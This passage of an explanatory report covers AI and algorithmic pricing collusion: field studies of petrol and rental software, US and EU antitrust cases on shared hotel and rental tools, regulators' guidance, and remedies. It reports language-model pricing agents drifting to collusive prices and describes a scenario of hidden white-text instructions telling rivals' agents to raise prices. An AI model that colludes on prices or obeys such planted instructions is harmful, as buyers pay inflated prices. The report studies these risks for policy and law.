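For each of the four signs, a statistical test identified the week with the sharpest change. A station counted as an adopter if at least two of its four changes fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations qualified.

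Some of these stations may have qualified by chance. If the four weeks fell at random over three years, roughly a quarter of stations would have at least two of them within a four-week period. The timing is better evidence than the number, because most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, when suppliers were promoting the software. Mislabeled stations would usually make the estimated effect too small.

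Stations that adopt pricing software may also differ from those that don't. An owner might buy it because margins are about to rise for another reason. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, assuming that headquarters sometimes helps with the cost. This works only if the brand's decision affects a station's margin through the software alone. If a brand changed its general pricing policy in the same summer, the estimate would include the effect of that change too.

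Adoption raised margins by about 15% on average, according to Clark and Ershov. A margin is the difference between price and cost, so the percentage effect on the pump price is much smaller. On a margin of 8 cents a litre, a 15% increase would be 1.2 cents.

Assad and colleagues found no increase in margins for stations without a local competitor. If the software raised margins only by predicting demand better, those stations should have benefited too. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software, and were then almost 40% higher than in markets where none did. In an earlier draft, they had estimated increases of 9% overall and 28% in two-station markets, so the size of the effect is less certain than the pattern across markets.

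In markets where every station had the software, adopters became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but not to follow a price increase. Immediate matching can keep prices high even if no seller punishes another. In the earlier example with linear demand, a seller that cuts its price normally takes customers from its rival. If the rival matches every cut at once, the seller can attract only new customers, and its sales are 10 − p. The most profitable price is then 5.5, the monopoly price, so a seller already charging 5.5 has no reason to cut its price.

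The main gap in this evidence is that nobody knows which stations used the same software, just as Hansen and colleagues could not see which algorithms Amazon's sellers used. Neighbouring stations may have bought the same supplier's algorithm, or different algorithms may have learned to respond to each other. Clark and Ershov propose a census of petrol pricing software to find out. The public price feed can't explain the result by itself, since stations without the software also had access to it, but it may have been necessary because the algorithms could use it to monitor rivals' prices and learn from them.

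### Faster software without a common supplier

Firms can also charge more because one of them changes its prices faster than the others. In Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay's model in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, this can raise prices above the usual competitive level even though no firm uses a collusive strategy.

One reason is price leadership, which also arises between Keppo and colleagues' patient and impatient agents. In the linear example, a seller that sets its price each morning would charge about 4.21 if its rival could respond within minutes, and the rival would then charge 4.05. Even with different software, the slow seller would earn 18.1 and the fast one 18.6, compared with 18 each at the competitive price.

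Under this theory, prices should rise even if only one of two petrol stations adopts a fast algorithm. Assad and colleagues found no such increase. However, the two margins in the example rise by only 7% and 2%, which could easily go unnoticed in noisy data. If all firms adopt fast algorithms, much higher prices are possible in the model, which is closer to what happened in Germany.

### Rental software in the United States

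Landlords are a better case for studying a tool that rivals definitely share. In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (2024), Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim combined information on which property managers had adopted pricing software with data on American apartment buildings from 2005 to 2019. Rents in buildings with the software rose more in booms and fell more in busts than rents in other buildings in the same market.

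Better forecasting would have this effect, but so could coordination. The linear example, with strong demand half the time and weak demand the other half, shows why responsive prices aren't enough to tell them apart:

| How the sellers set prices | Weak demand | Strong demand | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compete without knowing the state of demand | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Compete with separate forecasts | 3 | 5 | 4 |
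| Buy one developer's algorithm, as in Harrington's model | 2.5 | 5.5 | 4 |
| Forecast demand and maximise joint profit | 4 | 7 | 5.5 |

Prices respond to demand in the last three rows, but only joint profit maximisation raises the average price. A researcher who knew the sellers' costs could detect coordination by comparing average prices with those costs. But researchers mostly cannot observe landlords' costs, which include the value of keeping an apartment free for a tenant who would pay more.

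To get around this, economists first estimate how many tenants a building loses when it raises the rent. Then, for each theory of how landlords behave, they calculate the cost that would make the observed rent the best choice. Suppose demand is at the average level in the example and both sellers charge 5.5. Each seller's unit cost must then be 3.25 if they compete, or 1 if they maximise joint profit.

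We can tell which cost is right by comparing markets, but not from one market alone. Imagine that similar sellers charge 4 in a town where they use different software and 5.5 in a town where they share it. If sellers compete in both towns, sharing software would have to raise the cost of an identical product from 1 to 3.25. If they coordinate only when they share software, the cost is 1 in both towns. The second explanation is more plausible, unless there is some other reason for costs to differ.

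Calder-Wang and Kim used a test of this kind and rejected independent profit maximisation in favour of coordination among users of the same software. They estimated that coordination added about $25 a month to the rent of an apartment. In December 2024, the White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated an average cost of $70 a month for tenants in buildings that used such software, or $3.8 billion in total in 2023. These estimates depend heavily on how willing tenants are to move. If tenants are less willing than the researchers assume, even competing landlords would charge high rents.

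The test also can't show why landlords behave as if they were coordinating. They might be coordinating deliberately, or the software might make the same mistake for all of them. Hansen and colleagues' learning algorithms charged 5.5 in the linear example because they underestimated how sensitive buyers were to price, and the test would classify them as coordinating. Tenants pay the same rent either way, but the reason could matter in the lawsuits over rental and hotel software.

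In the example from Harrington's model, a common developer harms buyers by making prices vary more, without raising the average price. A test for higher average markups alone would miss this harm.

### Which explanation does each design isolate?

Rivals that use AI may end up with similar or high prices because they share a tool, because the tool pools their private data, because they all read the same public information, or because their separate programs adapt to one another. The field studies differ in which of these causes they vary.

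| Study | What varies | What remains mixed together |
|---|---|---|
| He | Whether investors can reach ChatGPT | A shared model, better research, and quiet days |
| Wu | Whether developers can reach their AI vendors | Slower programming at every stage, with no measure of similarity |
| Assad and colleagues | How many local rivals have pricing software | The same algorithm, or different ones that adapt to each other |
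| Calder-Wang and Kim | How many local landlords share software | A shared method and pooled private data |

There is more evidence on shared tools than on other kinds of shared context. The rental study includes direct observations of a shared tool in use, and the outage study relies on changes in access to one, though its results are open to other explanations. There is less evidence on pooled private data, because RealPage, the leading supplier of rental software, provided both a pricing method and a way to use other landlords' unpublished lease data. To separate the effects of the method and the data, researchers would need to compare landlords who use the same method with and without their rivals' data. Restrictions on the use of such data could make that comparison possible if landlords keep the software.

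Mutual adaptation is a plausible explanation for the German results, especially the immediate matching of price cuts. None of the four studies varies a common public input while keeping the tools the same. The closest test is still the simulation in which Dou and colleagues hid past prices from trading algorithms and the gain from collusion disappeared.

None of the four explanations has direct field evidence for language model agents that act on their own. The outage study comes closest because it provides evidence on a shared model, but people made the trades. The pricing studies cover software that predates the commercial use of language models, and the blockchain study found bots that didn't need a model to trade.

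Better evidence could come from the retirement of old models. When a developer withdraws a version, every agent that runs on it has to switch at about the same time, whatever is happening in its own market. Researchers could compare markets where all the rivals had used the retired version with markets where only one had. If sharing a model keeps prices high, prices should move more in the first group, provided that the rivals switch to different replacements. An outage at a news or data vendor would test shared context in the same way without changing the models. Both designs require knowing which models and feeds each firm uses, and firms seldom publish that information.

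## When does the law treat a common tool or signal as an agreement?

Competition law in the United States and the European Union forbids rivals from agreeing on prices, but it does not forbid high prices or matching ones. Tenants or hotel guests who show that shared software raised their bills must therefore also show that the firms using it agreed with one another, or at least knowingly cooperated. But these firms have usually signed a contract only with the software's supplier.

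### Why matching prices are lawful

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, the main American antitrust statute, bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. To find a violation, courts require an agreement that restrains trade unreasonably. An agreement between competitors to fix prices is illegal per se, which means nobody has to prove it did any harm. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

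In the EU, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers agreements, decisions by trade associations and concerted practices. In a 1972 case about dye manufacturers, the EU's Court of Justice defined a concerted practice as coordination that stops short of an agreement but knowingly replaces the risks of competition with practical cooperation. Firms can therefore break EU law without settling on a plan, but they must have had some direct or indirect contact. Each firm remains free to adapt intelligently to what its rivals do.

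The two petrol station managers therefore probably break no law in the United States or Europe when each posts the bulletin's "typical pump price" for fear of how the other would respond to a different price. Drivers still pay as much as they would if the managers had agreed on the price by telephone.

Lawyers have long disagreed about whether the law should treat tacit collusion, in which sellers coordinate prices without communicating, as an agreement. Donald Turner, later head of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, argued in 1962 that it should not, because no court could write a workable order against it. A seller in a small market inevitably knows that its rivals will respond, and a judge who told it to ignore them would end up regulating its prices. Richard Posner replied in 1969 that a seller who raises its price in the hope that others will follow is making an offer, which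 they accept by following. As a judge in 2015, however, Posner wrote an opinion rejecting a claim against mobile phone companies because the evidence was consistent with tacit collusion as well as with an agreement. Turner's objection has less force against software, because deleting an instruction from a prompt is easier than making a manager ignore competitors.

### What courts accept as further evidence

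American courts look for "plus factors", facts beyond matching conduct that point to an agreement. The usual three are a motive to conspire, conduct against a firm's own interests, and signs of a traditional conspiracy, such as meetings or assurances between rivals.

Motive and self-sacrifice are weaker evidence of an agreement than they seem, because two patient sellers who have never communicated also gain from high prices and pass up the immediate profit from undercutting each other. In a 1993 case about wood pulp, the Court of Justice held that matching prices prove a concerted practice only if nothing else plausibly explains them.

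When rivals deal with one another only through a common supplier or platform, American lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke arrangement. The supplier or platform is the hub, and its customers are the spokes. To treat the arrangement as price fixing, a court must find a rim, which is an agreement among the customers themselves.

The Supreme Court inferred an agreement from a common message in *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939). The manager of a Texas cinema chain sent the same letter to eight film distributors, naming all of them as recipients. Among other things, it demanded that the distributors require cinemas to charge at least 25 cents for evening showings of their major films after the first run. A distributor that complied alone risked losing business to the others, yet they largely complied. The Court held that it was enough that each distributor knew the plan called for joint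 action and took part.

### Two appeals over the same hotel software

Cendyn sells hotels a program called GuestRev that recommends a price for each room at least once a day and can post it automatically. Guests in Las Vegas and Atlantic City filed separate lawsuits against Cendyn and its hotel customers, and two federal appeals courts reached opposite results.

The Las Vegas guests first alleged that the hotels had agreed among themselves to follow Cendyn's recommendations. The trial court found too few facts to support this, and the guests abandoned the claim on appeal. They still argued that Cendyn's separate licences with each hotel had together raised prices. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, rejected this argument in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (Bea, 2025).

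The Atlantic City guests pursued the claim that the Las Vegas guests had dropped. Their trial court also dismissed it, but the Third Circuit revived it in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* on 29 July 2026.

| What the guests alleged | Las Vegas | Atlantic City |
|---|---|---|
| Non-public data | Each hotel gave Cendyn its own prices and occupancy | The same, continuously and in real time |
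| Pooling | No allegation that one hotel's data affected another's recommendations | The software used all the hotels' data to produce each recommendation |
| Acceptance of recommendations | Cendyn's marketing gave a rate of 90% | The hotels accepted 90%, and Cendyn scored them on how often they overrode it |
| Conduct against self-interest | Hotels put profit ahead of filling rooms | Hotels kept rates up as occupancy fell, at the expense of gambling income |
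| Agreement among hotels | Alleged, then abandoned | The main issue on appeal |

Bea reasoned that a licence requires a hotel to pay and Cendyn to supply the software, but leaves the hotel free to charge what it likes and to buy other software. The licence therefore did not restrain trade in hotel rooms, so the court did not need to apply the rule of reason. Economists expect every firm to put profit first.

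Bea illustrated why common advice need not reduce competition by imagining a research firm that tells every hotel on the Strip that guests like to sleep late. The hotels might all start selling a later checkout, but each would still want to win guests from the others. The example is less convincing for software that recommends prices to several rivals. In Harrington's model, a common developer designs its algorithm with both competing sellers in mind, and buyers are worse off even though each seller decides independently to use it.

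The American Antitrust Institute objects more broadly, in *AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion*, that the ruling creates a category of agreements exempt from the rule of reason. The full Ninth Circuit declined to rehear the case in December 2025, according to Law360's running record of the litigation, *Gibson, et al. v. Cendyn Group, LLC, et al* (2024). The Supreme Court declined to hear it in April 2026.

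### Why the Atlantic City claim survived

The alleged pooling changed what the other facts suggested. A hotel might accept 90% of recommendations because they are good or convenient, whatever its rivals do. But the Atlantic City guests alleged that each hotel knew its recommendations drew on its rivals' private data, knew its rivals' recommendations drew on its own, and expected those rivals not to undercut the recommended prices. The Third Circuit noted that exchanging information is not illegal per se but can support an inference of price fixing, and that firms rarely have a legitimate reason to let competitors benefit from such sensitive data. The hotels' ability to override the software did not matter, because rivals who agree on prices break the law even if they sometimes charge something else.

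The hotels also argued that they were unlikely to have conspired because they had adopted the software over 14 years. Matt Summers, arguing for the American Antitrust Institute, replied that a dismissal would give price fixers a "dangerously simple roadmap", according to his law firm, Berger Montague (2025). The court held that what mattered was the hotels' continuous use of the software and how their prices later moved. Software can also gain the ability to coordinate its users long after they buy it.

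The guests alleged that the hotels' occupancy fell by 8% from 2017 to 2019 while their room revenue rose by 22%, and that in 2022 the hotels rented 5% fewer rooms than in 2019 and charged 25% more for them. They attributed the motive to years of losses after the 2008 recession. They also quoted a Cendyn executive who had urged hotels to avoid the "race to the bottom", and alleged that Cendyn had led discussions with industry managers about avoiding price wars.

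The judges acknowledged that motive and acts against self-interest prove little in a market with few sellers, but thought casino-hotels were different. A casino-hotel with an empty room also loses the money a guest would have gambled, so falling occupancy should have led at least some of them to cut their rates. None did, and the court could think of "no other explanation" than collusion.

There is at least one other explanation. In the linear example, suppose that each room sold also brings in a gambling profit of g. This has the same effect as a lower unit cost, and the competitive price becomes

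4 − 2g/3

If g falls from 3 to 1.5, the competitive price rises from 2 to 3 and each hotel sells 7 rooms instead of 8, so prices rise and occupancy falls without any agreement. According to a footnote in the opinion, casinos' share of the industry's revenue fell from about 72% in the 2017 annual report to 55% in the 2019 one, which gives some reason to take this explanation seriously. Changes in how the reports count revenue may account for some of that fall, and the hotels would need evidence of what each guest gambled.

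At this stage, though, an alternative explanation does not defeat the claim. The Third Circuit had to assume the guests' allegations were true and decide only whether they made an agreement plausible enough to justify discovery, in which each side must hand over evidence. The judges took no view on how the software works and warned that the guests will face a higher burden later.

The source code and data records could settle the central question of whether the software pooled data from different hotels. If each recommendation used only the hotel's own data and public prices, the Atlantic City case will look much more like the Las Vegas one. If the software did pool data, the Las Vegas guests may have had a stronger case than they pleaded, unless the product worked differently in the two cities.

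The case is now back with the trial court, as A&O Shearman's *Third Circuit Reverses Dismissal Of Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Atlantic City Casino-Hotels* (2026) reported in September. Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026), in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels*, suggest that the ruling could lead to Supreme Court review. The two appeals do not directly conflict, because the Ninth Circuit never had to decide whether the hotels had agreed with one another. Bea wrote that the analysis might change if Cendyn had shared each hotel's confidential data with the others. Holland & Knight (2026) sees an emerging consensus that claims of an agreement can survive only if plaintiffs allege that non-public data was pooled.

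### What RealPage agreed to change

The RealPage settlement draws a similar line. The US Justice Department sued the company over its rental software in August 2024 and settled in November 2025. The department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) describes different terms for runtime, when the software calculates today's rent for an apartment, and for training, when developers fit the underlying model to past data.

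With limited exceptions, RealPage may not use competing landlords' non-public data at runtime. It may train models on such data only if they are at least 12 months old and do not come from an active lease. RealPage must also stop its models from estimating local effects for any area smaller than a state, redesign features that aligned rivals' rents or limited rent cuts, and accept a court-appointed monitor.

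Under the settlement, landlords can still use the same software, trained on the same historical data. The settlement should lower rents if they were high because the software used rivals' current figures, but it may change little if the cause was a shared method that underestimates how readily tenants will move.

The federal judge in North Carolina approved the deal in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). RealPage admitted no wrongdoing. The state's attorney general confirmed to WSOC-TV, a Charlotte television station, that North Carolina's own case was continuing. Private lawsuits are also pending in Tennessee, where the judge has kept state attorneys general out of the settlement talks but will consider their objections (Law360, *Judge Rejects Updated AG Bid To Join RealPage Deal Talks*).

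Several landlords have also settled with the Justice Department. The department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) bars the property company LivCor from using outsiders' non-public data or pooling data from buildings with different owners. In July 2026, its *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) for another landlord, Willow Bridge, described landlords as having agreed with RealPage itself to align their prices. On that theory, a landlord's agreement with its supplier can itself be unlawful, so the department does not need to prove an agreement among the landlords (a "rim"). The theory would be hard to reconcile with *Gibson* if a landlord's contract did no more than license software, but the settlements do not decide that question.

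### Signals inside a shared system

Rivals can also coordinate by reading one another's messages in a shared system, without pooling confidential information. In December 1992 the Justice Department sued eight U.S. airlines and the Airline Tariff Publishing Company, which collected fare data from the airlines and distributed it to reservation systems and other airlines. Anyone with access to a reservation system could see the fares.

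An airline could file a higher fare with a "first ticket date" some weeks away. If its rivals filed the same increase, the fare took effect. If they didn't, the airline could postpone the date or withdraw the fare before selling any tickets at that price. The department alleged that airlines negotiated this way and used "last ticket dates" and footnote codes to link fares on different routes. An airline that disliked a rival's discount on one route could threaten a discount on a route the rival cared about, and offer to end both.

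A seller that raises its price alone loses profit until its rival follows. An airline can propose an increase without that loss by announcing a fare that starts in the future. Customers learn little from the announcement, because the airline may withdraw the fare before they can pay it.

United and USAir settled at once, and the other six airlines and the publishing company settled in 1994. None admitted wrongdoing. The settlements banned first ticket dates and most last ticket dates, but left the common fare system running. The economist Amalia Miller later found that fares fell during the investigation and rose again after the settlement. Because there was no trial, no court decided whether the filings amounted to an agreement.

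The Court of Justice ruled on a shared message in *Eturas* (2016). About 30 Lithuanian travel agencies used the same online booking system. In August 2009 its administrator sent a notice through the system's internal messaging service announcing a 3% cap on online discounts. The software then reduced larger discounts automatically, though agencies could still offer more by taking extra technical steps. The national competition authority fined the system's owner and the agencies, some of which said they had never read the notice.

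The Court held that a national court could presume that an agency took part in a concerted practice if the agency knew the notice's content. The agency could rebut the presumption by publicly distancing itself, reporting the plan to the authorities, or giving other evidence, such as a record of systematically exceeding the cap. Since the agencies did not know who else had received the notice, a clear objection to the administrator could count as distancing.

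A court could infer from the sending of the notice that an agency knew about it, but only alongside other objective and consistent evidence. Each agency also had to have a chance to show that it had not received the notice or had not looked at it. Under *Eturas*, a firm's silence can count as participation if the firm knew about the notice.

### Four kinds of shared input

Pooled private data are the common input most likely to lead to liability. The Third Circuit quoted a test from Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting head of the US Federal Trade Commission: if a person may not collect every competitor's confidential pricing plans and tell them all what to charge, an algorithm probably may not either. The risk is greater in the EU, where exchanging current, confidential price data can itself be a concerted practice if it removes uncertainty about what rivals will do.

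The firms would answer that they never saw a rival's figures, only a recommended price, and that pooling improved their forecasts. That defence is weak if the price depended on those figures and the firms knew it, but better for a firm that did not know. In a 2016 case about contracts for school meals in Latvia, a consultant used one company's bid to prepare bids for two rivals. The Court of Justice held that the company was liable for an independent contractor's conduct only if it controlled the contractor, knew of the plan and meant to contribute, or could reasonably have foreseen the conduct and accepted the risk.

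When firms share a vendor but do not pool their data, each firm's use of the software is probably lawful in the United States. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group that supported the hotels, asked the Third Circuit whether petrol stations would break the law by using spreadsheets with the same pricing formulas. The judges agreed that courts should not condemn an industry merely for using the same software. Firms would still break the law if they agreed among themselves to adopt the vendor's recommendations, even if those recommendations were not binding. Bea left open whether a firm restrains trade by giving a third party binding control over its prices.

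Plaintiffs would argue that a vendor can coordinate its customers without any private data. It could program the software to charge the monopoly price only when the rival is also a customer, which Harrington's model rules out by assumption. This rule needs only a customer list and a rough idea of demand, so it would pass a test based on pooling private data. The plaintiffs' best evidence would be that the vendor told each customer about the rule and who else had it, which would make the facts similar to those of *Interstate Circuit*. In the EU, they could rely on the school meals ruling if customers could have foreseen what the vendor was doing.

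Firms that read the same public feed face even less legal risk. As Bea put it, a business need not "turn a blind eye to information" just because its competitors also have it. The Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) for Willow Bridge specifies that selling data by subscription does not by itself make them non-public.

The airline case is the other side's best argument, and it depends on who writes the feed. A news agency's report on fuel costs gives sellers a common fact, but a list of their own planned prices lets them make proposals to one another, particularly if they can withdraw a price before any customer pays it. Past prices are harder to classify. Dou and colleagues' trading algorithms needed them to sustain their restraint, but customers use them too, and a firm that only reads and responds to them probably hasn't agreed to anything.

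No court seems to have decided whether a shared default prompt can support a finding of agreement. Suppose several shops buy the same pricing agent and leave its instructions unchanged, including the profit wording that Fish and colleagues gave to GPT-4. Their prices could approach the monopoly level. But each shop would have chosen an instruction to seek long-run profit that it could lawfully have written itself, and might not know that its rivals use the same agent. American courts would probably see only parallel conduct, and EU courts would find no contact between the shops.

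The case changes if the prompt tells agents not to undercut the vendor's other customers, and the vendor advertises this. A shop that reads the advertisement and keeps the prompt is in much the same position as a film distributor with the Texas letter, or a travel agency that opened the notice. The shop's lawyers would argue that it bought a finished product for convenience and never accepted a plan. The other side would point to the prompt's wording, the advertisement and the shop's failure to remove the instruction when it was free to do so.

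The case is harder if only the software has read the instruction. EU courts hold firms responsible for what their employees do, even when managers don't know about it, but the school meals ruling is more lenient towards firms that hire outsiders. If judges treat an AI agent like an employee, the fact that it read the prompt might be enough to show that the firm knew. If they treat it like an outside contractor, the shop could escape liability unless it should have foreseen the risk. Treating agents as contractors would give shops a reason not to read the default prompt, though a judge might well conclude that a shop that let an agent set all its prices should have read it.

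## What can overseers do about correlation without an agreement?

Authorities in Britain and the European Union can sometimes act against firms that coordinate without an agreement, while the US Justice Department needs some kind of agreement. Researchers have tried several remedies in simulated markets, but the ones that lowered prices most reliably depended on a regulator knowing the competitive price, which real authorities seldom know.

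### What authorities have published

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority has the most direct way to address correlation without an agreement. According to its *AI and collusion* (2026), it may open a market investigation when rivals' algorithms soften competition by reacting predictably to one another. It can then remedy the coordination without establishing whether the firms had a common understanding. A market investigation leads to changes in how the market works, not to fines, which suits a case where nobody did anything wrong.

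The CMA also advises firms to stress-test their prompt wording and explicitly instruct agents not to collude. The two wordings Fish and colleagues tested led to very different prices, so it is sensible to rerun an agent with several phrasings. A merchant who doesn't know the competitive price will still struggle to tell which result is worrying. The CMA's other tools include leniency for firms that confess to exchanging sensitive information through a shared algorithm, and rewards of up to £250,000 for informants. Both require someone who knows about wrongdoing, and there may be no one who does when agents drift to a high price by themselves.

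EU law applies to tacit coordination through Article 102 of the EU treaty, which forbids firms to abuse a dominant position, including one that several firms hold together. Under guidelines the European Commission (2026) adopted on 3 September 2026, an authority that finds collective dominance without an agreement must show that the firms can reach a common view of how to coordinate, see whether the others keep to it, and expect a response that makes cheating pointless. It must also show that competitors and customers are too weak to upset the arrangement.

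The Commission writes that algorithms from platforms or third parties may help even dissimilar firms coordinate, and that AI may let firms observe rivals in markets where this used to be difficult. It adds in a footnote that algorithms may lead to more findings of collective dominance, though it admits that enforcement against tacit coordination has been rare.

The Commission's test may not fit language model agents well. It requires a credible deterrent to exist, though an authority need not prove that anyone threatened or punished a rival. Fish and colleagues' GPT-4 agents barely reacted to a rival's price cut, and Lee's Gemini agents usually held their price when a rival undercut them. Buyers could therefore pay collusive prices in a market that does not meet the test.

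Dominance is also lawful until the firms abuse it. The guidelines cover only exclusionary abuses, which the European Commission's *Application of Article 102 TFEU* (2026) defines as behaviour that excludes competitors from the market. They might apply if four shops' agents jointly shut out a cheaper newcomer, but would not if the agents merely settled on a high price. Article 102 does separately forbid unfair prices.

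American officials have concentrated on confidential data. Daniel Glad, who leads criminal antitrust enforcement at the Justice Department, said in a May 2026 speech, *Old Crime, New Code*, that a pricing case depends on whether the competitors agreed, not on whether the hub is a spreadsheet or a language model. He pointed out that most AI providers train on their users' inputs by default. If rivals feed confidential figures into the same model and know that it trains on them, the model could become the hub of a conspiracy.

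Glad told companies to find out which pricing tools they use, what data goes in, where the output goes and whether a tool pools competitors' private data. Saying "the model did it" would not count as compliance. A shop that runs a vendor's default prompt on public prices could answer all these questions honestly and still charge too much. More guidance may follow. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission opened a public inquiry in February 2026 into how competitors may collaborate, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026).

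Published text may contain private messages. Prompers, Ford and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI*, imagine competitors who hide instructions in their regular publications, using white text on a white background that human readers would not see. The instructions tell the other firms' agents to raise prices by a set percentage on a set date. If the firms planned this together, it would be ordinary collusion, despite the unusual method. *Agentic AI* also quotes earlier Commission guidance under which an algorithm, like an employee, "remains under the firm's control". On that view, a firm could not escape liability by pointing out that only its agent had read the message.

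### The laws in California and New York

California's law, *Business and Professions Code section 16729* (Public.Law), took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a common pricing algorithm as any methodology that two or more persons use and that "uses competitor data" to influence a price or commercial term. Using one is unlawful only as part of a conspiracy, or if the user or distributor coerces someone else into adopting the algorithm's recommendation.

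The definition is broad because lawmakers narrowed the prohibition instead. An earlier draft targeted algorithms that rely on non-public competitor data, as Morgan Lewis' *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard* (2025) recounts, but lawmakers dropped that ban. The bill's author told reporters she had revised it to avoid catching typical business practices, according to Bloomberg Government's *Algorithmic Pricing Restrictions Pass California Legislature* (2025). The final text does not distinguish between public and non-public data, as Paul, Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms* notes.

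New York's law covers only rented homes but goes further. The New York State Senate's *Agreements to not compete with respect to residential rental dwelling units* (2025) applies to software that collects rents, supply levels or lease dates from at least two separate landlords, processes them and recommends rents or other terms. It treats a landlord who knowingly or recklessly uses such a recommendation to set rents as having made an unlawful agreement, so nobody has to prove that the landlords agreed with one another.

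| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Users and distributors of common pricing algorithms in any industry | Residential landlords and their software suppliers |
| What makes use unlawful | A conspiracy or coercion | Following the recommendation knowingly or recklessly |
| Shared news feed without rivals' data | Outside the definition | Outside the definition |
| Shared prompt without rivals' data | Outside the definition | Outside the definition |
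| Shared prompt or tool that processes rivals' public prices | Probably a common pricing algorithm, but lawful without a conspiracy or coercion | Possibly covered, if it recommends rents |

The last row is an interpretation of the two texts, which no court seems to have tested. New York's definition doesn't mention confidentiality, but it refers to collecting data "from" landlords, which might not cover rents copied from a public website.

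The two petrol station managers who follow a bulletin's "typical pump price" would probably stay within California's law even if the bulletin's publisher calculated that price from competitors' data. A vendor like the one in Harrington and Ortner's model, which withdraws its service from sellers who undercut its recommendations, runs a greater risk of breaking the law. Its threat to withdraw service might count as coercion, which the statute does not define.

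California also made it easier to bring a case. *Assembly Bill 325, effective January 1, 2026* (2025), a letter from California's Division of Petroleum Market Oversight to fuel companies, quotes the new rule that plaintiffs need only allege facts that make a conspiracy plausible, not facts that tend to exclude independent action. This could matter a lot in cases involving AI agents, because outsiders can see matching prices but can't see the agents' prompts and logs until discovery.

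New York cannot currently enforce part of its law. RealPage sued, calling the law a ban on lawful speech and arguing that customers can use its software without drawing on competitors' non-public information (Common Dreams' *RealPage Sues New York*). A federal judge granted a preliminary injunction after finding the company "marginally" likely to win on free speech (Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law*). The state's attorney general has asked the judge to reconsider, which RealPage opposes (Law360's *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law*). If recommending a price is protected speech, publishing a prompt or a market report presumably has at least as strong a claim to protection.

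### Advice that makes everyone sell at once

Financial regulators worry about correlation even when it benefits nobody. If millions of clients' agents sell on the same day, the price collapses and most of the sellers lose money. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) lists the Bank of England, the Financial Stability Board and the International Monetary Fund among the bodies that have named herding as a way AI could threaten financial stability. It compares the danger to the crash of October 1987, when funds holding $60–90 billion of shares followed formulas that required them to sell as prices fell.

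Kohli simulated AI advisers that manage clients' portfolios of 20 shares, using real American share returns from 1990 to 2022. Each adviser forms a view of the shares and runs an automatic risk check every day. Some advisers reduce a client's holdings when prices become more volatile. Others halve the holdings once the client's portfolio has fallen more than 15% from its peak. All of them measure volatility the same way, so one wave of selling can make prices more volatile and trigger the next.

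The advisers' views are much less varied than their number suggests. In a large population, they vary like those of

1 / [(1 − h) × (ρ + (1 − ρ)H)]

independent investors. Here h is the share of variation that comes from a client's own circumstances, ρ is the part of the remaining variation that all AI providers have in common, and H is the chance that two random clients use the same provider. With h at 0.4, ρ at 0.48 and H at 0.66, Kohli's estimate for consumer chatbots, the result is 2.0. Spreading clients evenly over an unlimited number of providers would raise it only to 3.5.

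That improvement did not prevent market-wide selling. Kohli found that diversifying the providers changed the worst 1% of five-day falls that the advisers caused in the market index by only 0.2%. When advisers disagreed, money mostly moved from one share to another, but the risk rules triggered selling across all shares. Adding random noise to the advisers' views made things worse.

Three measures aimed at the rules worked much better: giving the advisers different thresholds, spreading their sales over several days, and adding a circuit breaker tied to their trading. Together these reduced the worst falls by 63%, at no measurable cost to clients. Varying the thresholds helped most against the volatility rule, and spreading out sales helped most against the 15% rule.

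This simulation used no language models. Kohli generated the views with equations and assumed that the selling followed fixed rules, so the weak effect of provider diversity partly reflects those choices. Diversity might matter more if agents sold because they had all believed the same false commentary, as in Ross and colleagues' experiment. Kohli does find that a compromised provider causes about 5.7 times as much damage in a concentrated market as in a diversified one.

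### Remedies for high prices

Authorities have used limits on data sharing more than any other remedy, and these limits suit cases where the software works by pooling confidential figures. They would not have affected the experiments with language models, where agents reached high prices using public prices and their own results. It would be hard to hide public prices from sellers without also hiding them from shoppers.

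A delay is easier to arrange, but in theory it has little effect on patient firms. In the linear example, sellers that reset prices weekly and can borrow at 10% a year could sustain the monopoly price even if a price cut went undetected for about six years. Language model agents may be less far-sighted. When Bichler and colleagues gave such agents only a summary of their own profits, the agents moved towards the competitive price.

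The evidence for requiring firms to use different models is weak. The CMA cites Keppo and colleagues for the view that a larger and more varied set of agents can reduce the risk of collusion. But average prices in Lee's mixed markets ranged from just above the competitive level to just above the monopoly level, depending on which models were combined. A regulator who required variety could end up with Gemini and Claude, the pairing that produced the highest prices, and some firms would have to give up the model that served them best.

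Randomness works against one mechanism. Hansen and colleagues' learning algorithms stopped overcharging once each tried a random price 1% of the time, independently of its rival. This costs a seller very little. In the linear example, charging 5 instead of the competitive price of 4 lowers profit for that round from 18 to 16, so doing it once every hundred rounds costs an average of 0.02 per round. Randomness may do less against agents that deliberately follow each other's prices, and private random numbers have not reliably made language models act independently.

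Marketplaces can also change what sellers gain from a price cut. The economists Justin Johnson, Andrew Rhodes and Matthijs Wildenbeest found that platforms can lower prices by showing price-cutting sellers to more customers, even when patient sellers try to collude. Suppose a platform in the linear example moves two customers per round from the more expensive seller to the cheaper one. A seller cheating against a rival at 5.5 then does best by charging about 4.88. It earns 30.0, compared with 22.8 from cheating without the platform's intervention, so the immediate gain from cheating nearly quadruples.

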